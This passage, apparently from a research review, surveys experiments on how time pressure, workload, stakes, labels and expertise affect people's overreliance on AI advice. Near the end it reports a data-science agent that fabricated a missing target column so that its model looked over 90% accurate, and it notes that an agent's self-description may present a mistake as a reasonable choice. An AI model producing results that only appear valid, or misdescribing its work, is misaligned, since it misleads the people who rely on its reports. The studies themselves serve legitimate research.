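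Practice may also explain part of the change, since people get faster with it and no group in this experiment did all four blocks without a timer. But practice is unlikely to explain the whole change. In the second experiment, people who saw advice first and never had a timer took 76 seconds per puzzle over 20 minutes. People with the same kind of advice in the first experiment also did 20 minutes of puzzles, but took only 48 seconds per puzzle in their untimed blocks.

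This carry-over could hide the effect of time pressure in any experiment that gives each participant every time limit, as the face-matching and pathology experiments did. Their participants may have kept some hurried habits when they had more time, which would make the conditions look more alike than they are. If the effect lasts, people who learn a job during a rush would keep checking too little afterwards, but Swaroop and colleagues followed their participants for less than an hour.

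They also divided participants into two equal groups by overreliance rate. Those who overrelied in the first half of the second experiment tended to do so in the second half too, with or without the timer. Questionnaires on personality and on enjoyment of thinking did not reliably predict who would overrely.

The best order of advice differed between overreliers and the other half of the participants. In a further group that saw a random mix of formats, overreliers under time pressure scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when it came after their own answer. The other participants did about as well in either order and were faster when the advice came first. This suggests that an employer could delay the advice only for overreliers, and only on hard cases. However, the researchers found this pattern in an exploratory analysis and have not tested a system that adapts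 in this way.

The people who overrelied less also did better than the AI system alone and better than people without advice. Some of that advantage comes from how the groups were defined, since rejecting wrong recommendations is one way to get puzzles right. But it largely remained when Swaroop and colleagues sorted people by their behaviour in the first half of the session and measured accuracy in the second half.

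Pathologists with more years of experience relied less on the AI's predictions, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Those who felt more confident during the assisted round relied more on the AI's predictions. Rosbach and colleagues examined these factors separately from the countdown, so their results do not show whether experience protects people from the effects of time pressure.

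### Moral decisions and essays

Many urgent decisions have no correct answer, unlike face matching and tumour estimates. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators. They had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. In some scenarios the choice was clear because there was either no risk to civilians or no enemy to attack. In others, an attack could harm civilians or infrastructure, but holding back could endanger allied troops. In half of the experiment, participants received an AI recommendation after reviewing the scenario and before deciding.

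Participants attacked in 95.8% of the scenarios that clearly called for it, 1.8% of those that clearly did not, and 60.3% of the dilemmas. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the time limit or the AI recommendations on these rates, but participants felt less responsible for their decisions with AI and with less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, average responsibility fell from 75.2 without AI to 69.1 with it, and from 73.3 with 15 seconds to 70.8 with 4 seconds. The shorter limit reduced it most in the dilemmas.

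The researchers had predicted that time pressure would make people rely too much on the AI system, and they interpret the lower responsibility ratings as support for this. But a person can feel less responsible for a rushed decision without having followed any advice. The researchers do not report how accurate the recommendations were or how often participants followed them. The attack rate cannot substitute for these figures, because it would stay the same if the recommendations persuaded people to attack in some scenarios and to hold back in an equal number of others.

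In writing tasks, people can use an AI system for part of the work and do the rest themselves. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to imagine that they sat on a city council. A company that had contaminated the local water was offering a settlement, and participants had to write an essay explaining whether the city should accept it. They had seven documents, some more trustworthy than others, and either 10 or 30 minutes. In a pilot without a time limit, people took 20 minutes on average.

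Some participants could question a chatbot only in the first third of their time, some throughout, some only in the last third, and some not at all. The chatbot was built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had access to the documents. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, reference to a document and judgement of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for fabrications, writing errors and repetition.

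| Access to the chatbot | Average essay score, 10 minutes | Average essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

The effect of access clearly depended on the time available, but not every difference in the table is reliable. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start scored significantly higher than people who got it at the end, but not significantly higher than people who never had it. Late access may have distracted people, since they had just over three minutes with the chatbot while they were trying to finish, and 38% of them said they could not use it effectively. With 30 minutes, people with early access scored lower, but no two groups differed significantly.

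The evidence is firmer that people who had the chatbot from the start gained less from extra time. When the time limit was 30 minutes instead of 10, scores rose by 3.0 points among people without the chatbot and by 3.9 among those with late access. They rose by 1.2 points among people with access throughout and improved little among those with early access. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout also remembered fewer of the documents' main ideas than people who never had it, scoring 2.0 out of 7 compared with 3.0.

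Zhi and colleagues compared the essays with the chatbot's responses to see where the arguments came from. With the longer limit, people who had started alone included roughly two more arguments that were not in those responses. People who had the chatbot from the start added almost none, even if they lost access after ten minutes and then had twenty minutes to work alone. This resembles anchoring on the chatbot's list of arguments, although people may also have stopped looking because they felt the list was complete.

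When time was ample, late access to the chatbot had the advantage of making essays less one-sided than those written without it, with about the same number of arguments. Eight people who had argued only against the settlement added arguments in favour of it after the chatbot became available.

The experiment shows a possible drawback of relying on mostly sound help, which is that people read and think less for themselves. This is different from overreliance in the sense of accepting wrong advice, since Zhi and colleagues found no case in their testing in which the chatbot misrepresented a document. A council member with ten minutes before a vote may accept that drawback, but one who has to answer questions about the documents the next day may not.

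### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because researchers shortened different parts of the decision. Hua and colleagues limited how long people saw the faces but let them consider the system's verdict for as long as they wanted. The short look gave people weaker evidence of their own and left them free to act on the advice. In experiments by Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), which Swaroop and colleagues summarize, people gave a first answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their answer. Reducing the time to observe the task before the first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, but reducing the time to revise usually decreased it.

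The reduction fits the anchoring account, since these participants started from their own answers. It also fits the simpler explanation that keeping an answer takes less time than changing it. When the advice comes first, accepting it can be quicker. That would explain why the timer increased overreliance most among Swaroop and colleagues' participants who saw the recommendation along with the puzzle. The pathologists also relied on the prediction more when time was short. They had given their unaided estimates two weeks earlier, so the prediction was probably the only figure they had in mind during the assisted round.

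Overreliance did not fall in Swaroop and colleagues' groups that answered before seeing the AI system's advice, although anchoring would predict a fall. The timer also hurried their first answers, and the researchers counted a person as overreliant whenever the final answer matched a flawed recommendation. A rushed participant who made the same mistake as the AI system on their own, and kept that answer, would be counted as overreliant without having relied on the advice.

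A time limit on the whole decision can also make people worse at catching errors. Salatino and colleagues describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, in which participants accepted or rejected automated advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They caught fewer of the errors in the advice when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25. Participants had to compare the options to judge the advice, so the shorter limit left them less time to check it.

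In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020), the effect of a shorter time limit depended on when the aid gave its advice. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each luggage X-ray, and worked alone, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before the inspection, and people performed worse under the shorter limit whether or not they had an aid. In the second experiment, the advice came after the inspection, and the shorter limit harmed only the performance of people who worked alone.

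In their summary, Rieger and Manzey report that time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment. They conclude that an aid can reduce the harm from time pressure, but only if people make their own assessment first. Rosbach and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short, but the results in the summary are about performance, and Rieger and Manzey report no such decrease there.

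The face-matching results support that conclusion, since participants answered first and the advice roughly halved the drop in performance from a short look. The alien puzzle results do not, because accuracy fell by about 0.03 under the timer whether people answered before or after seeing the advice. One reason may be that people who have seen advice can still work through a puzzle from the rules on the screen, whereas people who search an X-ray for 4.5 seconds cannot recover what they missed. People could also take longer under the puzzle timer when they needed to.

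Relying more on advice helps or hurts depending on how reliable the advice is. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their overall performance when it was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a similar result from Rice and Keller (2009). Given enough time, people tended to ignore a highly reliable aid, and so did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure they tended to follow its advice, and so did as well as the aid or better.

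Switching to agree with an AI system can therefore improve or reduce accuracy, depending on how reliable the system is. In the face-matching experiment, participants switched to a right verdict 1,513 times and to a wrong one 138 times, so switching was likely to help even people who could not tell which verdicts were wrong. The pathologists' AI system was much less reliable, and more than half of the times they crossed the 25% threshold to agree with it, they introduced an error.

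## Experiments with queues, competing tasks and higher stakes

People can be overloaded even without a deadline. A pharmacist may have all afternoon to check a batch of prescriptions and still miss a wrong dose because a customer keeps asking her questions. In *Unveiling users’ algorithm trust*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore treat time pressure and cognitive load as separate influences on how much people trust an algorithm.

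The rule for when a check is worth its time suggests that different kinds of load should have different effects. When there is a queue, each check delays the people waiting. A second task makes a check less likely to catch an error, because the person gives it only part of their attention. Both are reasons to check less. People should check more when the penalty for mistakes is larger, because each error they catch then matters more.

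### Customers in a queue

Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, ran a laboratory experiment with a queue of simulated customers who each wanted a joke. Participants saw how each customer had rated four jokes, from −10 to 10, and recommended one of eight others. Some participants also had an algorithm that used the same four ratings to predict which joke the customer would like best. They had to press a button to see its choice, which also selected that joke, and could then submit it or pick another.

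Customers arrived at random during five rounds of five minutes. In the high-load version, an average of 7.5 arrived each minute, or one every eight seconds. Participants earned more when customers liked the joke, and still more when customers received it soon after arriving. They earned nothing for anyone still in line at the end of a round.

A participant who spent ten seconds on each customer would serve six a minute and have seven or eight people waiting by the end of a round. With five people in line, spending one more second on the current joke delays six customers by a second each. Unlike a countdown, the queue doesn't force the participant to stop thinking, but each extra second delays more customers as the line grows.

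Snyder and colleagues measured whether participants followed the algorithm and how long they took. Suppose one participant presses the button and submits the algorithm's joke after four seconds, while another presses the button, reads the alternatives, and submits the same joke after fourteen. Both have followed the advice, but only the first has kept up with the arrivals.

Participants used the advice more when customers arrived quickly and when the algorithm was better. Compared with people who had no algorithm, those with the better one made better recommendations, and those with the worse one made slightly worse recommendations. Having an algorithm improved the speed of service far less, and only for participants who had both a heavy load and the better algorithm, although everyone would have gained from working faster.

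Heavier load probably raised the use of advice partly because pressing a button takes less time than comparing eight jokes. But busier participants also got more practice, and because the screen showed the payoff from the last customer, serving more customers gave them more evidence of how well the algorithm did. *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), an earlier version of the work, found that the effect of load grew over time and attributed this to the extra experience and feedback. Some of the increase may therefore come from learning. Comparing participants after the same number of customers, rather than the same number of minutes, would help separate learning from pressure.

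That version also found that participants generally relied very little on the algorithm, even though relying on it improved their performance. Load therefore reduced this underuse of the advice.

Distrust can still keep the queue long. The University of Michigan's article about the research, *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, reports that the roughly 400 participants were averse to using the algorithm's recommendations to make fast decisions. Snyder explains there that "workers have to trust an algorithm to take its advice quickly". The participants with a heavy load and the better algorithm fit this explanation, because in later rounds they increasingly accepted its choices by default and worked especially quickly. But people may also be slow to accept a choice because they feel responsible for it or want to read the jokes, so slow acceptance doesn't prove distrust.

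Accepting by default worked because the algorithm was good. A participant who formed the same habit with the worse algorithm would have served customers faster but given them worse jokes. An employer who measured only the length of the line would see an improvement in both cases.

### Harder cases and second tasks

Difficult cases cause mistakes with or without a computer's help, so a rise in errors under load doesn't by itself show overreliance. Lyell and colleagues (2018) had 120 medical students prescribe medicines in simple and complex cases, with correct, incorrect or no computer support. The errors made without support show how many more mistakes students make because of complexity alone.

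In an invented example, students make errors in 10% of simple cases and 30% of complex ones without support, and in 35% and 55% with incorrect support. Incorrect support adds 25 percentage points in both kinds of case, so complexity makes the work harder without making the support more harmful. If students with incorrect support instead made errors in 75% of complex cases, the support would add 45 points there, and complexity would make overreliance worse.

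*Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (Cao, 2026) is a related experiment, registered in August, in which each participant will complete eight reasoning and decision tasks of varying difficulty. Every task comes with an AI recommendation, which is sometimes wrong. The experiment can therefore show whether difficulty widens the gap between correct and incorrect advice, but not how well people would do without advice.

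The firmest result on competing tasks still comes from the older monitoring experiments, in which having other work to do made even experienced pilots miss more of an automated system's failures.

Cognitive load may also make people willing to hand part of a task to an algorithm. In *Offloading under cognitive load*, Wahn and Schmitz (2023) gave participants the demanding task of tracking several moving objects at once. Participants were willing to hand over part of the tracking, although research on algorithm aversion had found that people are often reluctant to give work to an algorithm. This shows reliance, but it is weak evidence about overreliance. Someone who gives up half of the objects to concentrate on the rest may be making a sensible choice, and participants did not have to judge advice that might be wrong.

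### Tired operators

In an experiment with 32 engineering students, tired participants checked an automated aid's diagnoses more and accepted them less readily, although tiredness might be expected to have the opposite effect. The students supervised a simulated life-support system that controlled oxygen, pressure and other conditions. When a fault occurred, the aid gave a diagnosis, and the students could look up the readings needed to confirm it. For half of them, the aid also carried out the repair once they approved it. The researchers warned all the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and told them to check its diagnoses.

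Each student worked one session during the day and one between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis late in the second session, which took place during the day for half of the students and at night for the other half.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked, of those needed to confirm a diagnosis | 92% | 97% |
| Time before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
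| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The students relied too much on the assistant less often at night, when they rated their workload higher, which contradicts the simple claim that load causes overreliance. Among those who met the wrong diagnosis by day, the seven who followed it had looked at an average of 61.5% of the readings needed to check it, while the nine who rejected it had looked at all of them. How much students checked was a better guide to whether they followed the wrong diagnosis than how loaded they felt.

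Along with this extra care, the students reported more effort at night and were slower at a side task, confirming a communication link. Those whose aid carried out repairs also had more trouble at night when they had to work without it again. The students seem to have put the diagnoses, which they saw as their main job, ahead of the side task. In the older monitoring experiments, participants put other tasks ahead of checking the automation. Whether load leads to more errors may therefore depend on whether people see checking the system as their main job or as a side task.

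The result comes from a single wrong diagnosis per student and 16 students in each group, so the experiment needs repeating. The students also had time to spare. The researchers suggested that the extra checking may happen only when the overall workload is fairly low and people have to make an effort to stay awake. A tired nurse with a full ward may not have three more seconds for each decision. In addition, the students knew they were tired and could compensate for it, whereas a person distracted by a conversation may not notice what they have missed.

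### Changes in trust from one case to the next

Load may also affect what people learn about a system as they use it. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (*Human Factors*, August 2026) examined whether load affects only some of the ways people update their trust from trial to trial. Its subtitle describes the result as evidence for selective effects.

A simple model shows why it matters where load has its effect. Let T be a person's trust, expressed as the share of advice they expect to be right. After right advice, T moves a fraction a of the way towards 1. After wrong advice, it moves a fraction b of the way towards 0. If the system is right with probability p, trust settles around the value at which the two movements balance:

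T = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose the system is right 80% of the time. If a and b are equal, trust settles at 0.80 and is well calibrated. If load halves b, so that people respond less to errors, trust settles at about 0.89, which is too high. If load halves a instead, trust settles at about 0.67, which is too low. If load halves both, trust still settles at 0.80 but takes longer to get there. A busy person will therefore keep trusting a system for some time after it becomes less accurate.

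The model leaves out much of what shapes trust, such as reputation or how serious an error was, but it shows that "load impairs trust updating" could mean too much trust, too little trust, or trust that adjusts too slowly. Researchers could not tell slow adjustment from a lasting bias with a single questionnaire at the end of a session. The model also makes the results from the queue of customers harder to interpret, because a heavy load gives people more cases to learn from, but they may learn less from each one.

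### Money at stake

In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) increased the consequences of mistakes without adding work. In the first version of their paper, online workers judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, first on their own and then again after seeing an AI prediction. The AI model was right on 86% of a standard test set, but the researchers picked reviews so that about half of its predictions were wrong. They did not tell the workers how accurate the model was.

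One group received fixed pay. The other group could earn bonuses. On half of the reviews (high stakes), the bonus was up to $2, and each mistake took off $0.80. On the other half (low stakes), the bonus was up to $1, and each mistake took off $0.10. The researchers ran the experiment once with 85 people and again with 76, who also saw an explanation that highlighted the words behind each prediction.

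The researchers measured how often people with a wrong first answer switched to correct advice, and how often people with a correct first answer kept it when the advice was wrong. Abandoning a correct answer to follow wrong advice is called a negative consultation.

| Compared with fixed pay | Switched to right advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | More often | No significant difference |
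| Low stakes | No significant difference | Less often |
| High stakes, with explanation | No significant difference | Less often, but not reported as significant |
| Low stakes, with explanation | No significant difference | Less often |

The first version had the subtitle *Performance Pressure Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making*, but only one of these eight comparisons shows a significant improvement, and two show significant harm. Even if the stakes had no effect, eight independent tests would have about a one in three chance of producing at least one significant difference. The improvement was tiny, at 0.023 on a scale from −1 to 1. Accuracy was about the same with fixed pay (48%) as with money at stake (49%), and both are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

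Haduong and Smith's paper makes the result sound better than it was in two ways. First, the abstract reports that people resisted wrong advice more often in high-stakes reviews than in low-stakes ones. However, they resisted it no better than people with fixed pay, and the difference arose because resistance was lower in the low-stakes reviews. Second, the paper describes the increase in correct switching as less overreliance. That measure includes only cases where the advice was right, so the increase shows less underreliance.

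People may have shifted their effort from the low-stakes reviews to the high-stakes ones, as the checking rule predicts. They spent an average of 69.2 seconds considering the advice on high-stakes reviews and 62.6 seconds on low-stakes ones. But the times varied so much that the difference was not significant, so the experiment gives little support to that explanation.

The revised version tested 302 people from another recruitment site. It kept the monetary loss, added a 30-second time limit, and used explanations written by ChatGPT as well as highlighted words. The monetary loss now had mixed effects, and the time limit was more clearly harmful. In the statistical models, people under pressure were less likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong (a coefficient of −0.043) and were less accurate overall (−0.016), both significant. They were also less likely to switch to right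 advice, but this result was not significant at the 5% level. The models have a single term for pressure, so they do not separate the effect of the monetary loss from that of the time limit.

The larger experiment did not find the improvement reported in the first version. The two versions used different people and conditions, so the change may have more than one cause, but weak effects in small samples often fail to replicate. The first sample was also unusual because the researchers had rejected about 75% of submissions, which came from people who failed attention checks, were distracted or used AI to write their answers.

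In the revised models, explanations did more harm than pressure. They were associated with a drop of 0.069 in the share of right answers that people kept when the AI's advice was wrong. In the first version of the paper, Haduong and Smith suspected that the explanations were too persuasive, and that people who did no better than chance at the task might have treated the AI as an authority.

### Load with conversational assistants

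Most of these experiments used a system that gives a single answer. A chatbot can itself add to the user's load, because the user has to write a request, read the reply and often ask again. *Performance Trust in AI Reduces Cognitive Workload* describes writing and refining prompts as a new task that can increase workload.

Researchers have measured cognitive load during this kind of work more often than they have varied it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an AI agent to analyse data while thinking aloud. Those who trusted the agent more reported lower cognitive load and greater satisfaction, but raters did not judge their work to be better. In a laboratory study of 36 people using an augmented-reality system, those who reported a higher mental workload trusted the system less, especially when a language model guided them. Neither result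 shows whether trust or load came first. Trust may reduce load by making people check less, or a smooth session may increase trust and reduce load.

Of these experiments, only the one on deadlines let people interact with a chatbot. Zhi and colleagues varied the time people had to write an essay with it. The evidence on queues comes from an algorithm that picks jokes, and the evidence on sleep loss from an aid that diagnoses faults. The experiments on second tasks used automated controls and object tracking. Haduong and Smith's participants read explanations that ChatGPT had written in advance, but they could not ask it questions.

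These results may not apply to conversations with an assistant. In the joke experiment, participants could take advice by pressing one button, so a long line made the algorithm more attractive. If they had needed to type a question and read a paragraph for each customer, participants with five people waiting might have stopped asking.

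## Experiments on how people form expectations of an AI assistant

An accountant starts using an AI assistant in the week before a tax deadline, and she has to decide how closely to check its answers before she knows how often they are wrong. She might go by its first few answers, how sure it sounds, what a colleague has said about it, or how well it did on a different task. In the rule for when a check is worth the time, p is how accurate she expects the advice to be. She will check too little if p is too high and too much if it is too low.

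### First experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of what they presented as an AI system. Each image came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms but wrong for 12 of the next 40. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the suggestions were simulated, but the radiologists believed they came from a newly developed product.

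| Radiologists | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had more than 15 years of practice on average, according to the trade publication Inside Precision Medicine, and still misread more than half of the images with wrong suggestions. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow the system when it suggested a higher category than the true one.

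The system's first ten suggestions were all right, so a reader who began with no opinion about its accuracy could reasonably estimate it at about 92%. On the later images it was right only 70% of the time, and a system with 70% accuracy would get its first ten answers right only about 3% of the time. Staff could similarly overestimate a new assistant if they try it on easy cases and then use it on hard ones.

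However, every reader had the same good start, so the experiment cannot show how much that start contributed. Readers might have followed the same wrong suggestions after a mixed start. They also had a suggestion for every image, so part of the gap in the table may come from correct suggestions improving their ratings. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that the readings in the experiment had no consequences.

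In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, in 20 brain scans, once with AI findings and once without. In some scans, the AI system had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Each group had so few readers that one unusual person could change the result a great deal.

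People can also learn to expect an image to be clear when the system marks nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cases where the AI system had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI system, and these extra misses are omission errors.

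An AI assistant's early mistakes lower people's trust in it but don't always make them rely on it less. Jones and colleagues found that most people adopted a model's fifth answer right after it had argued for four wrong ones.

### The wording of an answer

Users who cannot check an answer may judge it by how it is written. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in the answers of three language models with the models' own confidence, meaning the probability that each model assigned to its answer. Users do not normally see this probability.

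The researchers looked at two gaps between people and the models. The calibration gap concerns how well confidence matches accuracy, and the discrimination gap concerns whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. People who saw the models' usual explanations did worse than the models on both measures.

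Steyvers and colleagues also collected people's ratings of other types of explanation. When the researchers chose the type of explanation based on the model's confidence in each answer, both gaps narrowed for all three models. The models therefore contained information that would have helped people calibrate their trust, but the usual explanations did not convey it.

The researchers applied this selection to ratings they had already collected, so they did not test how people would respond to an assistant that always matched its wording to its confidence. The method also depends on the model's confidence being accurate. If a model is confident and wrong, confident wording will make the error more convincing.

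Long answers can also take more time than they save. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, asked people to construct an argument with the same logical form as an example. OpenAI's GPT-4o tended to give wordy replies that were hard to follow. People who used it took about 111 seconds longer than people who worked alone, although other participants had predicted it would save more than two minutes. An accountant with a deadline might not take the time to read such a reply closely, and might accept its conclusion because the reasoning looks thorough.

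People often check an AI agent's longer pieces of work by reading the agent's description of what it did. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), biologists checking analyses that an agent had run on their data consulted the agent's written explanation on 50 occasions and the code on 31. On 32 occasions, a biologist could not tell what the agent had done or what settings it had used.

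The researchers did not judge whether the analyses were correct, so the counts do not show which kind of check worked better. But a system's explanation of its own analysis is weak evidence that the analysis is correct, because the system may describe a mistake as a reasonable choice.

### Reputation and labels

People sometimes judge advice by its source before they have experience of it. In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) found that people relied too much on advice merely because they knew it came from an AI system. Participants followed the advice even when it contradicted both the information in front of them and their own assessment, often harming others as well as themselves.

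*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. One way to reconcile the two results is that people give extra weight to any source they regard as expert, so an AI label would have little effect when the alternative is a respected specialist.

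Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using three features such as the shape of the tail. They then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether they attributed the recommendation to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether they described that source as extensively tested or still in testing.

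Cadets changed their answer significantly more often when the source was labeled as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when it was labeled as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the source was labeled as an AI system or a person had no significant effect on them. Neither label had a significant effect on the 702 members of the public. Both effects were significant in the full public sample of 9,000 adults, however, so detecting a small effect may require a large sample.

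Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right, so the label contained no information about accuracy, and paying attention to it could not help. The habit is still sensible outside the experiment if the claims about testing are true.

General attitudes to AI may be less likely to affect behaviour. The pilot study *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* tried to influence radiologists' attitudes to AI in different ways before they read mammograms, and found no significant difference between the four groups. However, a pilot study could easily miss a modest effect.

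Even telling people how accurate a system is may have limited influence. Hua and colleagues told participants how accurate a face-matching system was, but the participants still rejected many of its correct answers.

### From one task to another

People also use success on one task to predict success on another. This works fairly well with human colleagues because their abilities tend to go together. Someone who can prepare a company's tax return can almost certainly add up a column of figures. A language model learns from text in a very different way from a person, so it may do well on a task that people find hard and fail on one they find easy.

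*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* studied 20 professionals who had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees will leave a company, using an AI agent that could write and run code. The data did not record who had left, a fact stated in the written instructions. Left to itself, the agent tended to invent the missing column from the same data it then used to make the predictions. The finished model appeared to be more than 90% accurate, but only because it was predicting values the agent had calculated from the model's inputs.

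Fifteen participants ended up with a trained model, and 11 of those models had this flaw, which none of the 11 participants noticed. When a human analyst produces a complete program with charts and a clear report, a manager can reasonably assume that the analyst also avoided such a basic mistake. With the agent, a complete and working program was poor evidence that the analysis was valid.

A mistaken inference of this kind changes which checks seem worthwhile. Suppose an assistant is right on 95% of questions about tax rules and 60% of questions that involve long calculations. The accountant has asked it only about rules, so she expects 95% accuracy on the calculations too. In the claims handler's example, a check takes 0.4 minutes and catches 60% of errors, and an error wastes ten minutes. With those figures, checking advice that is 95% accurate saves 0.3 minutes on average, which is less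 than the check takes, so she skips it. On the calculations, the same check would have saved 2.4 minutes on average.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) suggests that an assistant should show people where it has succeeded and failed in each subject as they work, instead of giving them one summary of its abilities beforehand. In its experiment, people answered questions in teams with AI systems, and only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI answers. Deferring to the AI systems was mostly sensible, since people alone got little more than a third of the questions right. It would be riskier in a subject where the AI systems were weak and people had no way of knowing.

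### Expertise and training

People who know a task well can also base their expectations on the AI's answers, because they can sometimes tell when one is wrong. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, cadets switched from a right answer to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier trials with an AI recommendation, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages are of all such trials, including ones where the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

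The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. This conclusion is doubtful because the analysis seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI system agreed from the start. According to the paper, it covers trials in which the AI system contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets did five easier trials each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which gives about 524 trials with AI advice. The analysis includes 516. Cadets who already agreed with correct advice had no reason to change their answer, and would wrongly count as having rejected it.

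The same counting problem would make the rates for wrong advice too low, since a person who had already made the same mistake as the AI system could not switch to its answer. It would lower the public's rate more, because their first answers were probably wrong more often. The true difference between the groups may therefore be larger than reported.

The experiment cannot establish that the difference arose because military or AI training protected the cadets. In the practice round, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is close to guessing, and a person who is guessing loses little by following advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the groups also differed in other ways. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI tools.

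Cadets and the public had almost the same average score for trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but they differed on whether AI is more accurate than humans. Among the public, the share who thought it was exceeded the share who disagreed by 27 percentage points. Among cadets, the share who disagreed was larger by 7 points. Similar overall trust scores can therefore hide a difference in the belief that matters most for checking AI's output.

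Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a randomized trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with access to a language model's suggestions. Some physicians received suggestions with serious errors deliberately added in three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

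Among the 20 professionals who worked with the data-science agent, those with more expertise understood their results better but finished less of the work. On questions about the model they had just built, the eight experts averaged 51%, compared with 22% for the ten novices who got far enough to be scored. The experts' work also contained somewhat fewer serious errors, but the novices' work was about 15 percentage points more complete. The instructions came from a recruitment test that gave applicants several days, so anyone who checked the agent carefully was likely to run out of time.

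Expertise helped only when people used it. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding, and the experts with low scores had left most of the work to the agent. One of them gave the task to several agents at once and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Across both groups, people who stayed more involved understood more (a correlation of 0.73) but completed less (−0.59).

Trust before the session predicted participants' confidence in their finished work, with a correlation of 0.68, but did not predict the work's quality. If people judge the result partly by what they expected, a poor result may not lower their expectations next time. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said they would be, and only four of the 20 participants changed their self-rating after the session. All the participants worked at one company, and the researchers present these patterns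 as ideas for larger studies to test.

People did much better at overriding wrong advice in an experiment with photographs of everyday things. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) asked 132 people to sort 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bottle". An AI classifier gave suggestions for 192 of the photographs. Depending on the group, the classifier was less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate.

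All three classifiers improved people's accuracy, even the one that was less accurate than people. In each group, accuracy came close to an upper limit that the researchers calculated by counting a photograph as correct if either the person or the classifier got it right. Participants must therefore usually have known which of the two to believe.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest three reasons: people are experts at recognizing everyday objects, participants had to rate their confidence in each answer, and they saw the correct answer after every photograph. The display may also have helped, because it shaded each category according to the probability the classifier assigned it, so several categories were faintly shaded when the classifier's confidence was low. The experiment did not vary any of these features separately, so it cannot show which mattered.

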